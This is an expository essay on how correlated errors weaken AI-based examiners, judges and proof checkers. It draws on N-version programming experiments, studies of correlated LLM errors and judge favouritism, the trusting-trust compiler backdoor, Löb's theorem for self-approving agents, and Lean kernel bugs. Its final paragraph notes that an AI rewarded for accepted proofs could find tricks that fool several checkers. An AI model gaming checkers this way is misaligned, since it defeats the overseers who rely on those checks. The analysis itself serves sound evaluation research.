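The size of the effect depends mainly on how many of the candidates' faults lie in the shared blind spot. Let the chance that a candidate is faulty before the examination be *p* = 20 per cent, and assume for simplicity that each faulty candidate has one fault and that sound candidates always pass. A share *s* of the faults lies in the shared blind spot, where the examiner misses everything. The examiner misses 10 per cent of the rest. A faulty candidate then passes with probability

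*m* = *s* + 0.1(1 − *s*),

and the chance that a candidate who has passed is faulty is

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

For 1,000 candidates, of whom 200 are faulty, this gives:

| Share of faults in the blind spot (*s*) | Faulty candidates that pass | All candidates that pass | Chance of a fault after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 874 | 8.5% |
| 0.6 | 128 | 928 | 13.8% |
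| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

With no shared blind spot, a pass cuts the chance of a fault to about an eighth of what it was. At *s* = 0.6, a pass cuts that chance by less than a third, and at *s* = 1 it leaves the chance unchanged.

At *s* = 0.6, 120 of the 128 faulty candidates that pass have a fault in the blind spot. The chance that a candidate has such a fault rises from 12 per cent before the examination to 12.9 per cent after a pass, because the examiner removes candidates with other faults but none with these.

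An examiner's blind spot does little harm if candidates rarely have the faults it hides. Common ancestry is dangerous because it raises *s*. Whatever caused the candidate's fault may also have left the examiner unable to detect it.

Developers can raise *s* further by using the examiner during training. Suppose they run it on the 1,000 candidates above and repair the 72 faults it finds. Of the 128 faulty candidates left, 120 have a fault in the blind spot, so *s* is now 0.94. Using the same examiner for the final examination lowers the chance of a fault only from 12.8 to 12.2 per cent, even if it judges the remaining visible faults afresh.

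A second examiner may or may not help. For candidates that have passed the first examiner at *s* = 0.6, the chance of a fault after another pass is:

| Second examiner | Chance of a fault after both passes |
|---|---|
| Same blind spot, misses 10% of other faults independently | 13.1% |
| No blind spot, misses half of all faults independently | 7.4% |
| No blind spot, misses 10% of all faults independently | 1.6% |

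The second examiner with the same blind spot barely improves on 13.8 per cent, and adding more like it could not bring the figure below 13.0. An independent examiner that misses half of all faults is much more useful. For search systems, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* letting several language models vote and excluding any that share a lineage with the system under test. They consider this more robust than reserving one model for evaluation, because the reserved model's training data may overlap with those of the models it grades.

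Testers who don't know about the blind spot will be far too confident. If they believe that each of the two examiners independently misses 10 per cent of all faults, they will put the chance of a fault after two passes at 0.25 per cent. The true figure in this example is about 50 times higher. They can't find the mistake in the examiners' records, because faults inside the blind spot never appear there. They need another source, such as failures in service.

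### Human examiners share errors too

Human examiners also learn from the same textbooks and from each other. Goel and colleagues cite research showing that human interviewers prefer candidates with knowledge and traits like their own. The objection is that if these shared influences and biases don't make human examinations worthless, they shouldn't disqualify AI examiners either.

The objection is correct that the argument also applies to people. Two pilots from one flying school may fit its premises just as well as two models from one company. Replacing an AI examiner with a human one therefore doesn't guarantee independence, particularly if the AI pilot learned by imitating human flights and picked up human habits.

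An authority that suspects its human examiners share an error can look for someone with different training, but another copy of a model is the same examiner. Human pilots' errors have also appeared in accident reports for decades, while a new AI-based examiner has no such record. The argument only requires us to discount its passes until we have some evidence about the faults it misses.

Another reason Clarke and Dietz give human judges a special status is that search engines exist to serve people, so what people find useful is the standard. This reason applies less well to flying, where a landing can be unsafe even if every examiner approves of it. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) notes that when human labels are treated as the gold standard, they can't show when a model's judgment has become better than a person's. In aviation, measured outcomes can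 sometimes show which is right when the two disagree.

### Thermometers

A deeper objection is that all measurement began with instruments that nobody had certified. In *Inventing Temperature*, the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how early thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. When a mercury thermometer showed 50 degrees, one with alcohol showed 44 and one with water showed 26. Their readings matched at 0 and 100 only because those were the fixed points of their scales. To find out which was right in between, scientists needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

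They escaped through what Chang calls epistemic iteration, in which each stage of knowledge builds on the previous one and corrects it. As Isaac tells the story, people first judged heat by touch and noticed that fluids expanded roughly in step with their sensations. They used this to build devices for comparing temperatures, then used the devices to correct their judgments by touch. For example, a cave may feel warmer in winter than in summer, but the devices showed that it was warmer in summer.

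This defeats the demand that every examiner be validated by something already known to be reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects that demand to an ancient sceptical puzzle, the problem of the criterion. If we may trust a source only after showing that it is reliable, and can show this only with sources we already trust, we can never begin. An AI-based examiner could likewise start with human examiners' verdicts as its reference and later help correct them.

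The history of thermometers doesn't show that instruments of the same kind can validate each other. Scientists noticed the problem because mercury, alcohol and water expand differently, so thermometers filled with them gave different readings. Three mercury thermometers would all have shown 50 degrees, so comparing them would have revealed nothing about mercury.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses a narrower case of circularity, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when they get hotter. The thermometer relies on mercury expanding with heat, so the test presupposes its answer. The experimenter can avoid this by calibrating the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which doesn't rely on thermal expansion. An AI-based flight examiner could similarly be checked against something that doesn't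 rely on its training data, such as a measured touchdown speed.

### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins argued that even such outside checks don't settle a dispute by themselves. His main example, which Feiten summarises in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, is the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected about seven peaks a day with a large aluminium bar. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his critics found fault with five of them.

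Physicists needed a good detector to find out whether gravitational waves existed, but they couldn't tell which detectors were good without already knowing the answer. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. *Pramana* (2026) describes a similar regress for language models that judge other models. Measuring a judge's accuracy requires correct answers. If the available answers are incomplete, improving them requires a better judge, and that judge needs testing too.

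In Collins's view, calibration alone could not have ended the dispute over Weber's gravitational-wave detector. Weber's critics sent electrostatic pulses through their own detectors and found them at least as sensitive as his. Collins replied that this assumes a pulse affects the bar as a gravitational wave would. One researcher did object that a pulse acts on one end of the bar and a wave on all of it. Collins thought physicists ended the dispute by agreeing on how to interpret the calibration.

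The point applies to test flights that pilots fly badly on purpose. An AI-based examiner that fails all of them may still miss real faults if those don't resemble the staged ones. Testers choose which faults to stage, so the test omits any fault they haven't thought of.

Calibration can have value despite Collins's argument. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that it is a reasonable way to validate results independently of how physicists interpret them (Perovic 2017, *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*). Collins also found that physicists judged experiments partly by reputation, university prestige and even nationality, but Feiten points out that scientific criteria may still have been available. Testers can check whether staged faults resemble real ones, for example by comparing them with accident records. An examiner that misses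 obvious staged faults has failed, whatever the subtler ones look like.

### Partly independent sources

Sources don't have to be completely independent to support each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that it would be a remarkable coincidence if two very different instruments produced the same false pattern of dots, since each has its own systematic errors.

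The same reasoning applies to examiners. Suppose that at *s* = 0.6 a second examiner shares half of the first one's blind spot and independently misses 10 per cent of everything else. Of the 120 faulty candidates in the first examiner's blind spot, 60 are certain to pass again and about 6 pass by chance, along with, on average, fewer than one of the 8 others. The chance that a candidate is faulty after passing both examiners is then 7.7 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent if the second examiner shares the whole blind spot, so partial independence is clearly worth having.

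It is hard to measure how circular a validation is. Two examiners will often agree if both are accurate, but also if both make the same errors, so testers can't tell which is happening from the rate of agreement alone. They need some cases with known answers, or at least some knowledge of what the examiners have in common.

Isaac gives an example from physics in which that knowledge was available. Early in the twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, by several methods. Jean Perrin derived it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron with oil drops and calculated the constant from that. In his experiment, Brownian motion was only a source of noise, so an error in the theory of Brownian motion would have affected the two results differently.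 Their close agreement is therefore strong evidence for the value.

But both methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not treat their agreement as establishing this assumption in the same way. AI-based examiners may share assumptions too. If two of them learn from different pilots' flights but take their limits from the same manual, their agreement supports their reading of a flight but not the manual's limits.

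## How often AI systems share errors

The more faults the candidate and examiner both miss, the weaker a pass is as evidence. That number has to be measured, and the oldest measurements come from software engineering. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program for the same task. A computer runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

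### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. To decide, it checks 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and it produces 241 results in all.

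The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that no single set could remove the same fault from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

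Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

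The faults behind the joint failures appeared in programs from both universities, so one classroom's teaching can't explain them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

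### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They objected that it used students, a casual development process and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

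*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that counting identical faults doesn't test whether programs fail independently. A vote goes wrong when programs fail on the same input, and different faults can cause this. In Knight and Leveson's own programs, some of the faults behind joint failures had looked unrelated. The paper also cites a NASA study that rejected independence, using 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. This is one side of the dispute, but the NASA result carries weight because one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that reported it.

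When Knight and Leveson combined their programs in threes, voting still cut the average failure rate from 700 in a million to about 40 in a million. The programs' individual failure counts imply a rate of about one in a million if they had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that these are averages, and that some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

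### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why keeping programmers apart isn't enough. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input *x*. We can call this the difficulty of *x*. If we choose two programs independently, the chance that both fail on that input is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives

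P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the square of the mean failure rate, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if all inputs are equally difficult and positive otherwise. So if difficulty varies, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though nobody copied anything.

Suppose 10 per cent of inputs are hard, so that a program fails on each of them with probability 0.1, and no program ever fails on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01 per cent of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.1 × 0.1², or 0.1 per cent, which is ten times as many. The difference of 0.09 per cent is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. Once the first program fails, we know the input is hard,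 so the chance that the second also fails is 10 per cent instead of 1.

A majority vote among three such programs fails on 0.28 per cent of inputs. A single program fails on 1 per cent, and the vote would fail on 0.03 per cent if the programs failed independently. Voting raises the failure rate on inputs that most programs get wrong. If each program has a 60 per cent chance of failing on an input, the majority fails about 65 per cent of the time.

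The formula also applies to examiners if θ is the chance that an examiner misjudges a particular flight. Two examiners with different teachers will still make some of the same mistakes if some flights are harder to judge than others. Shared errors therefore don't prove a common origin, and choosing unrelated examiners won't eliminate all of them.

### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to cover programs developed by different methods. An input that is hard for programmers using method A may be easy for those using method B, so each method has its own difficulty function:

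P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to find the same inputs hard, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. In the example above, suppose each method finds 10 per cent of inputs hard, but not necessarily the same ones:

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both fail | Compared with independence |
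|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10% | 10 times |
| Half | 0.05% | 5 times |
| One in ten | 0.01% | The same |
| None | 0 | Never |

In theory, different methods can thus fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming this for a real system. They also warn that a very different method may be so much less reliable that using the better method twice would be safer.

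Keeping developers apart also has drawbacks. Airbus used separately developed programs in the flight controls of its A320, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on them. Boeing decided against separate development for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and systems engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements.

### The same experiment with coding agents

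In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems instead of students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and test software. The agents ran 23 models between them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and used each model to write one version in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

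On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts about 115. This is 3.7 times the prediction, compared with about ten times for the students, but it doesn't follow that the agents shared fewer faults. One very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. Without it the prediction is about 30, and at least 419 joint failures remain. (The students' results included a similar program, so the two ratios are hard to compare.)

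Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle contains them if they form an obtuse triangle. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Some agents also made errors when comparing angles with limited precision, as some of the students had.

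Ron and colleagues regard the results as strong evidence for N-version programming, since a vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain, however, comes from outvoting the one very bad program, without which single programs average about 173 failures. Voting worked very well against unusual faults but did almost nothing about the common one. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68 per cent never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs, but the other groups averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as a typical faulty program has on its own.

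The experiment covers one small program whose specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it, or other people's solutions to it, in training. The experiment is still the closest comparison available between people and AI systems on the same task.

### When language models choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers far more models, though mostly older ones. The researchers took models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions) and HuggingFace (349 models, 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

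When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. These figures exclude questions that both models got right, which would otherwise account for most of the agreement.

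Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Two people who had never met would also tend to pick the same trick option. The study doesn't show how much of the overlap comes from such options and how much from similar training.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that models are becoming more alike. Another is that an accurate model's few remaining errors fall on questions with an especially tempting wrong option. A third is that some of the official answers are wrong, so good models agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. In that case, the overlap is harmless.

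This measure also differs from Knight and Leveson's, which counted how often programs failed together, whether or not their outputs matched. An examiner that only passes or fails candidates can be wrong about each one in only one way, so the important figure for two such examiners is how often both are wrong.

### Agreement, shared error and favouritism

Suppose two examiners each judge 90 per cent of flights correctly and make their errors independently. Both will be right on 81 per cent of flights and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent without any tendency to make the same errors.

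The similarity measure that Goel and colleagues use, called CAPA, corrects for agreement of this kind. For pass-or-fail verdicts it reduces to

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent examiners with the same accuracy. If the two examiners agree on 91 per cent of flights, κ is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5 per cent of flights instead of 1 per cent. A rise of 9 points in agreement can therefore hide a more than fivefold rise in joint errors.

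A simulated job market in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* illustrates why testers also need cases with known answers. Each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Random ranking would have left about 0.3 per cent without one. But some applicants may have been unsuitable, and firms that correctly turn down the same person are not sharing an error.

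When an AI evaluator accepts another system's wrong answer, it may lack the knowledge to detect the error. It may also be able to detect the error but be biased towards related models, and so more lenient when the work resembles its own. Hiding which system produced the work, or rewriting it in a neutral style, may reduce this bias but won't help an evaluator that lacks the knowledge.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* isolates the effect of a judge's ignorance quite well. Each judge supplied only an answer key and was never shown the other models' work, so it could not have favoured any model's style. Even so, judges often inflated scores most for models from their own company.

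Goel and colleagues' experiment is consistent with both causes. Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51 per cent right compared with 41 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

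Across all the models, judges tended to give higher scores to those more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because better models both earn higher scores and resemble good judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation was still substantial, between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. This correlation doesn't show whether the judges missed similar models' errors or liked their familiar style.

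Leaderboard developers have tried to avoid favouritism by not ranking the model that acts as judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) shows why this may not be enough. It tested judges on "student" models trained on text those judges had written, and found that each judge clearly favoured its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and it was hard to detect where quality is a matter of opinion.

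The same problem could arise in a flight school for AI pilots. If one model both generates the demonstrations and judges the final flights, it may reward a pilot for flying in the style it taught. The instructor and examiner could be separate programs with different names, so checking only the names would not reveal that both use the same model.

A tester could separate the two causes by giving a judge the same faulty answer once in its student's words and once reworded by an unrelated model. If the judge misses the fault both times, it probably doesn't recognise the fault, but if it misses it only in its student's version, favouritism is the more likely explanation.

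### How much a different developer helps

The obvious remedy is to choose an examiner from another developer, and two of the studies allow a rough estimate of how much this reduces the overlap in errors. For the leaderboards, the table gives the rates that the researchers' statistical model implies for two AI models of average accuracy. For the coding agents, it covers only pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

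| What differs | Measure of overlap | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company (Helm) | Same wrong answer when both err | 62% | 60% |
| Company (HuggingFace) | Same wrong answer when both err | 46% | 40% |
| Company and basic design (HuggingFace) | Same wrong answer when both err | 54% | 40% |
| Coding agent | Failed on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |

On HuggingFace, changing both the company and the basic design removes about a third of the overlap above chance. On Helm, changing the company removes less than a tenth. These figures come from comparing existing models, not from experiments that changed one feature at a time, so they give only a rough idea of what a buyer would gain by switching.

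None of these studies varied the training data alone, so they can't show how much separate data would help. A company's name is also a poor guide to a model's origins. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Differences between models can also help when one model trains another. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers labelled by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models. The stronger model improved more on tasks where the two differed more, probably because the weaker model's labels then contained more that the stronger one hadn't learned.

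A larger change of method may reduce the overlap further. For example, an authority could pair an AI-based examiner with a program that measures touchdown speed and distance. If either can fail a candidate, adding the program can't increase the number of false passes, though it may fail more good candidates. The program helps only if it catches faults that the AI-based examiner misses, and measuring the landing won't reveal poor judgment earlier in the flight.

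Testing can make examiners more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse. If two developers correct their examiners using the same recorded flights, both will remove the faults those flights expose. The remaining faults will be ones the recordings don't reveal, and the two examiners may well share them.

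Direct evidence of independence is also hard to get when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. If two examiners each missed one dangerous flight in 1,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss the same flight once in a million. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million dangerous flights without a joint miss, as many as it would take to show that a single examiner missed only one in a million. Without such a test, the only well-supported figure is each examiner's own rate of one miss in 1,000.

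## Compilers and proof checkers that certify other programs

Programmers and logicians deal with shared errors by making the part that people must trust small enough to read or easy to replace, and letting machines certify the rest. They do this instead of estimating how often two examiners fail together.

### A compiler that reproduces its own fault

A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source code, so their findings apply to the executable only if the compiler translated the source faithfully. Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and build each new version with the previous one.

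In 1974, Paul Karger and Roger Schell pointed out in a security review of the Multics operating system that a fault hidden in a compiler could survive indefinitely as the compiler was used to compile new versions of itself. Ken Thompson made the problem famous in a 1984 lecture.

Suppose an attacker adds two instructions to a compiler's source code. The first inserts a secret password whenever the compiler translates the login program, and the second inserts both instructions whenever it translates a compiler. She builds this version once and then deletes both instructions from the source, but the executable still contains them and copies them into every later version of the compiler.

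Reading the source of the compiler or the login program doesn't reveal the corruption. Recompiling the compiler doesn't remove it, because the corrupted executable reproduces itself exactly.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, analysed a remedy that uses a second compiler. Let A be the suspect executable and T another compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, A's developers built it from its own source code using an earlier copy of A:

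1. Compile A's source code with T. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit for bit.

Stage 1 doesn't look like A, because T chooses different machine instructions. But if T translated correctly, stage 1 does what A's source code describes, and so does A if it is clean. Given the same source code, the two therefore produce the same output, and stage 2 matches A. If A contains hidden instructions, stage 1 lacks them and stage 2 differs from A. (If a different compiler built A, step 1 uses that compiler's source code instead.)

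The method assumes that T correctly translates the source code in step 1. T can be slow, mistranslate other programs, or contain a trapdoor that doesn't affect this test. Wheeler's proof also assumes that the source code in step 1 describes a compiler that translates A's source correctly. The computer that runs the test must work properly.

A match shows that A corresponds to its source code, but people still have to read that source to check that it is harmless. An attack can cause a mismatch, but so can an ordinary bug in T or a timestamp in the output. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the large industrial C compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberately planted fault.

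The compiler T is a trust anchor, but each sceptic can choose a different one. An attacker would escape detection only by planting the same trapdoor in every compiler a sceptic might try. A single compiler without the trapdoor is enough to produce a mismatch, whereas a majority vote among three programs fails if two of them are wrong.

### Milawa's eleven levels

For some programs, a mathematical proof can show that the source code is right, which diverse double-compiling can't do. In a formal proof, every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. For example, "B or C" follows from "A or B" and "not A, or C" by a rule called Cut. A program that checks only steps like this can be short, but proofs made of such small steps are enormous. Practical provers take larger steps, which requires more code and leaves more room for mistakes.

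*A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis, 2009) describes Milawa, a prover built to solve this problem. Its first level accepts only the most primitive steps. *A “Self-Verifying” Theorem Prover* (Moore, 2009) lists that level's rules, which include Cut and induction, and its 52 axioms about the programming language Lisp. One axiom is that the first element of a pair made from *x* and *y* is *x*. Davis argues that the first-level program is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by reading and discussing it, as mathematicians do with ordinary proofs.

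Level 2 accepts larger proof steps than level 1. Level 1 checks a proof that every formula level 2 accepts can also be proved at level 1. Level 2 can then check a similar proof about level 3, and so on up to level 11, the full prover.

Davis used the full prover to find the proofs about the lower levels. This isn't circular, because the prover only wrote those proofs and the trusted checker had to accept them. Moore states in *Milawa* that if the full prover claims to have proved a formula, there is a longer proof, which nobody has to produce, that the trusted checker would accept given enough time and memory.

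According to Davis, trusting a computer-checked proof requires protection against computer mistakes, confidence in the logic, and a sound program. The chain of levels addresses only the program's soundness, and people still have to judge level 1 themselves. They must also trust the logic, the hardware, and the Lisp runtime that executes the prover.

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) uses another prover, HOL4, to extend the evidence of Milawa's soundness down to the machine code. This replaces trust in the runtime with trust in HOL4 and in a mathematical description of the processor, which the physical chip still has to match.

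### What a system can't prove about itself

We must still trust the logic, partly because of two theorems. Let *T* be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a program can check. Numbers can encode formulas and proofs, so *T* can express statements about its own proofs. Write *T* ⊢ *A* for "*T* proves *A*", □*A* for the arithmetical sentence meaning "*T* proves *A*", and ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. *T* is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥.

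Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

if *T* is consistent, then *T* ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem concerns individual sentences:

if *T* ⊢ □*A* → *A*, then *T* ⊢ *A*.

In words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *A*, then *A* is true" only when it can prove *A* anyway.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *T* proves □*A* → *A*, and add ¬*A* to *T* as an axiom. The new system proves ¬□*A*, which means that *T* doesn't prove *A*. *T* doesn't prove *A* exactly when the new system is consistent. The new system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Hence *T* already proves *A*.

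If *T* could prove □*A* → *A* for every *A*, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

A system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including the one that says it is consistent. Similarly, an impostor can sign his own root certificate.

Milawa doesn't conflict with either theorem. Level 1 checks a proof that level 2 accepts only statements that level 1 could also prove. Checking it doesn't establish that level 1's theorems are true, so people have to judge that on other grounds.

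A stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one consistent. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) cites such a proof for Lean, a program widely used to write and check mathematics. The proof relies on standard set theory with extra axioms that say certain very large infinite sets exist. Anyone who doubts those axioms gains little from the proof, but mathematicians have studied the axioms for far longer than they have used Lean.

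### Machines that approve their successors

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to a machine that builds its own successor. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, examines how the first machine could know that later ones will keep to its goals. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this setting as a formal proof that the successors' conclusions will be true.

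Suppose machine M1 takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. It wants to build M2, which follows the same rule but can find proofs that M1 can't. M1 can prove that if M2 takes action *b*, then *T* proves "*b* is safe". To approve M2, it needs to conclude that *b* really is safe:

□Safe(*b*) → Safe(*b*).

By Löb's theorem, M1 can prove this only for actions whose safety it can already prove. But M1 built M2 to handle situations that M1 can't work out in advance, so it can't use this argument to approve M2, even though both machines use the same rules.

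One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker system. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that *T*₀'s theorems are true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. A machine using *T*₁₀ can approve one using *T*₉, but after ten generations the last machine uses *T*₀ and can't approve a successor in this way. Each generation also reasons with fewer assumptions than the one before, which is a drawback if successors are meant to be improvements.

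A later answer uses probability instead of proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. For any chosen length, the procedure eventually assigns high probability to the claim that its formal system has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that length. It also eventually gives appropriate weight to its own later probabilities. But these results don't establish how long this takes, so they can't be used to certify a particular machine today.

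Developers can also keep the proof checker fixed and let only the rest of the machine change. The machine then never has to approve a new checker, but it can't improve its standard of proof.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to machines that require a general proof. A flight examiner gathers evidence instead, and the theorem doesn't limit how good that evidence can be, so it doesn't rule out one AI system usefully examining another.

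### Proofs written by AI

In Milawa, an untrusted prover wrote proofs for a trusted checker, and AI companies now use Lean in the same way. A person or an AI system writes a proof, Lean translates it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks those steps by the same rules regardless of who wrote the proof.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalizing and checking it took another 17. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that a rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also relied on Lean.

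On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Many have Lean proofs, but Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that only about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. Readers have to check the arguments for the rest themselves, and OpenAI warned that some of these might contain errors.

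OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean is good at catching a wrong sign in a formal proof, but it can't detect a wrong citation or a hypothesis that the mathematician didn't intend.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel is a program too, and a *soundness bug* can make it accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported such a bug in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version, in its entire release history. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants.

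Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). Days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that starting from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, eventually leads to 1.

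Kumar's false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written independently in a different language. The developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, attribute this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel failed to inspect one part of the proof, and that part contained something the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the kernel's bug because its programmers had adapted the relevant code from the kernel.

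The developers concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two different bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. This conclusion is reasonable for accidental errors but less reassuring when someone searches for errors, because a single proof can contain a separate trick for each checker. Using two checkers still makes the search harder, but multiplying their failure rates no longer gives the chance that both accept a false proof. An AI system rewarded for every accepted proof could find such tricks without anyone intending it.

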